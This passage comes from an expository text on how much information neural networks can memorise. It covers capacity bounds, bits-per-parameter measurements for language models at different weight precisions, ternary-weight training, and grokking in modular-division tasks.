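for some constant $C$. The inputs must have length 1 and must not be too close together, and no layer may be extremely narrow. The construction starts with random layers whose units rarely fire. This makes the inputs nearly orthogonal to one another, so a later unit can fit the label of one input with little effect on the rest. In the other direction, the VC dimension of a threshold network is at most of order $W\log W$, counting all of its connections.

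So the number of labels grows roughly in proportion to the number of connections, but the theorem is too imprecise to replace a measurement, because $C$ is not specified and $\log^5K$ is about 500,000 for a million labels.

### Bits memorised by trained networks

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (*How much do language models memorize?*, 2025) measured the capacity of language models by training them on random data. Each training sequence had 64 tokens drawn uniformly from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained 704 bits that no model could predict without memorising. After training, they calculated how many bits they needed to encode the data with the model's help, and subtracted this from the total. They increased the amount of data until the difference stopped growing.

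For models with up to about 20 million parameters, the memorisation limit was close to 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.86 million parameters memorised about 25 million bits, the content of roughly 36,000 sequences. Increasing the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. *Local Redundancy* (2026) made similar measurements on other kinds of networks.

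| Network | Bits per weight | Random bits memorised per weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary perceptron, best possible weights | 1 | 0.833 | 83% |
| Language model (Morris and colleagues) | 16 | 3.51 | 22% |
| Language model (Morris and colleagues) | 32 | 3.83 | 12% |
| Time-series model (*Local Redundancy*) | 16 | 1.7 | 11% |
| Vision model (*Local Redundancy*) | 16 | 1.0 | 6% |

The perceptron's figure is a proved maximum over all weights, whereas the others are what one training procedure achieved. This is why Morris and colleagues describe their values as lower bounds. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026), for example, measured adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of a fixed language model. One adapter stored 2.00 bits per parameter, but several others scored zero on the largest datasets because 16,000 training steps were too few to memorise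 any sequence well enough to count.

Reducing the precision of trained weights eventually destroys some of what they store. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), a study of heavily compressed language models, reports that Allen-Zhu and Li measured about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, with almost no loss at 8-bit precision and about 0.7 bits per parameter at 4-bit precision.

Training with low-precision weights from the start is different, because the memory saved can be used for more weights. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) used fitted scaling laws to estimate the best precision for a language model limited to 8 GB of weights. The estimate was 2 bits with evenly spaced weight values and 1 bit with values chosen by clustering.

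However, one-bit or ternary weights may store much less than they could. *Linger and Lose* (2026) trained language models with ternary weights on invented biographies whose information content was known. With a standard learning-rate schedule, some models retained only 6% of the capacity of the same model trained with 16-bit weights. They had memorised more earlier in training and then lost most of it, although their general prediction quality was only modestly worse. A different schedule, with the same number and precision of weights, raised the final capacity by a factor of 2.7 for models with 25 million parameters and 4.3 for models with 50 million, so the lost capacity came from the training.

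### What the weights can hold and what training puts there

The counting bound limits ternary weights to 1.58 bits each in any network, so no training method can make them memorise the 3.6 random bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured at 16-bit precision.

A network with enough capacity to memorise its data may learn a rule instead. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small language-model-style networks on division modulo a prime number. With random labels, these networks stored about 0.785 bits per parameter. For the prime 113, the training set has 6,328 equations with about 6.8 bits per answer, or 43,300 bits in total. A network with 55,000 parameters should therefore have just enough room to memorise it, but networks somewhat larger than this learned the rule straight away.

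Song and Ye explain this by the time needed to memorise random labels, which grew exponentially with the share of the capacity that the labels filled. Their fitted formula gives about 37 passes through the data when the labels fill a tenth of the capacity and about 3,100 when they fill half. A small network therefore learns the rule before it can memorise the answers, while a larger one memorises first and generalises later, a delay known as *grokking*.

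Morris and colleagues found a different order with ordinary text. Their models memorised individual sequences until their capacity was full, and only then began to generalise. We therefore cannot predict from capacity alone whether memorisation or generalisation will come first.

The capacity also does not determine how a network behaves on new inputs. At the capacity of the binary perceptron, two typical solutions have an overlap of 0.56. They agree on every stored pattern but give different outputs on about 31% of new random ones. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) found that trained image classifiers that had perfectly memorised the same random labels also differed substantially on unseen images.
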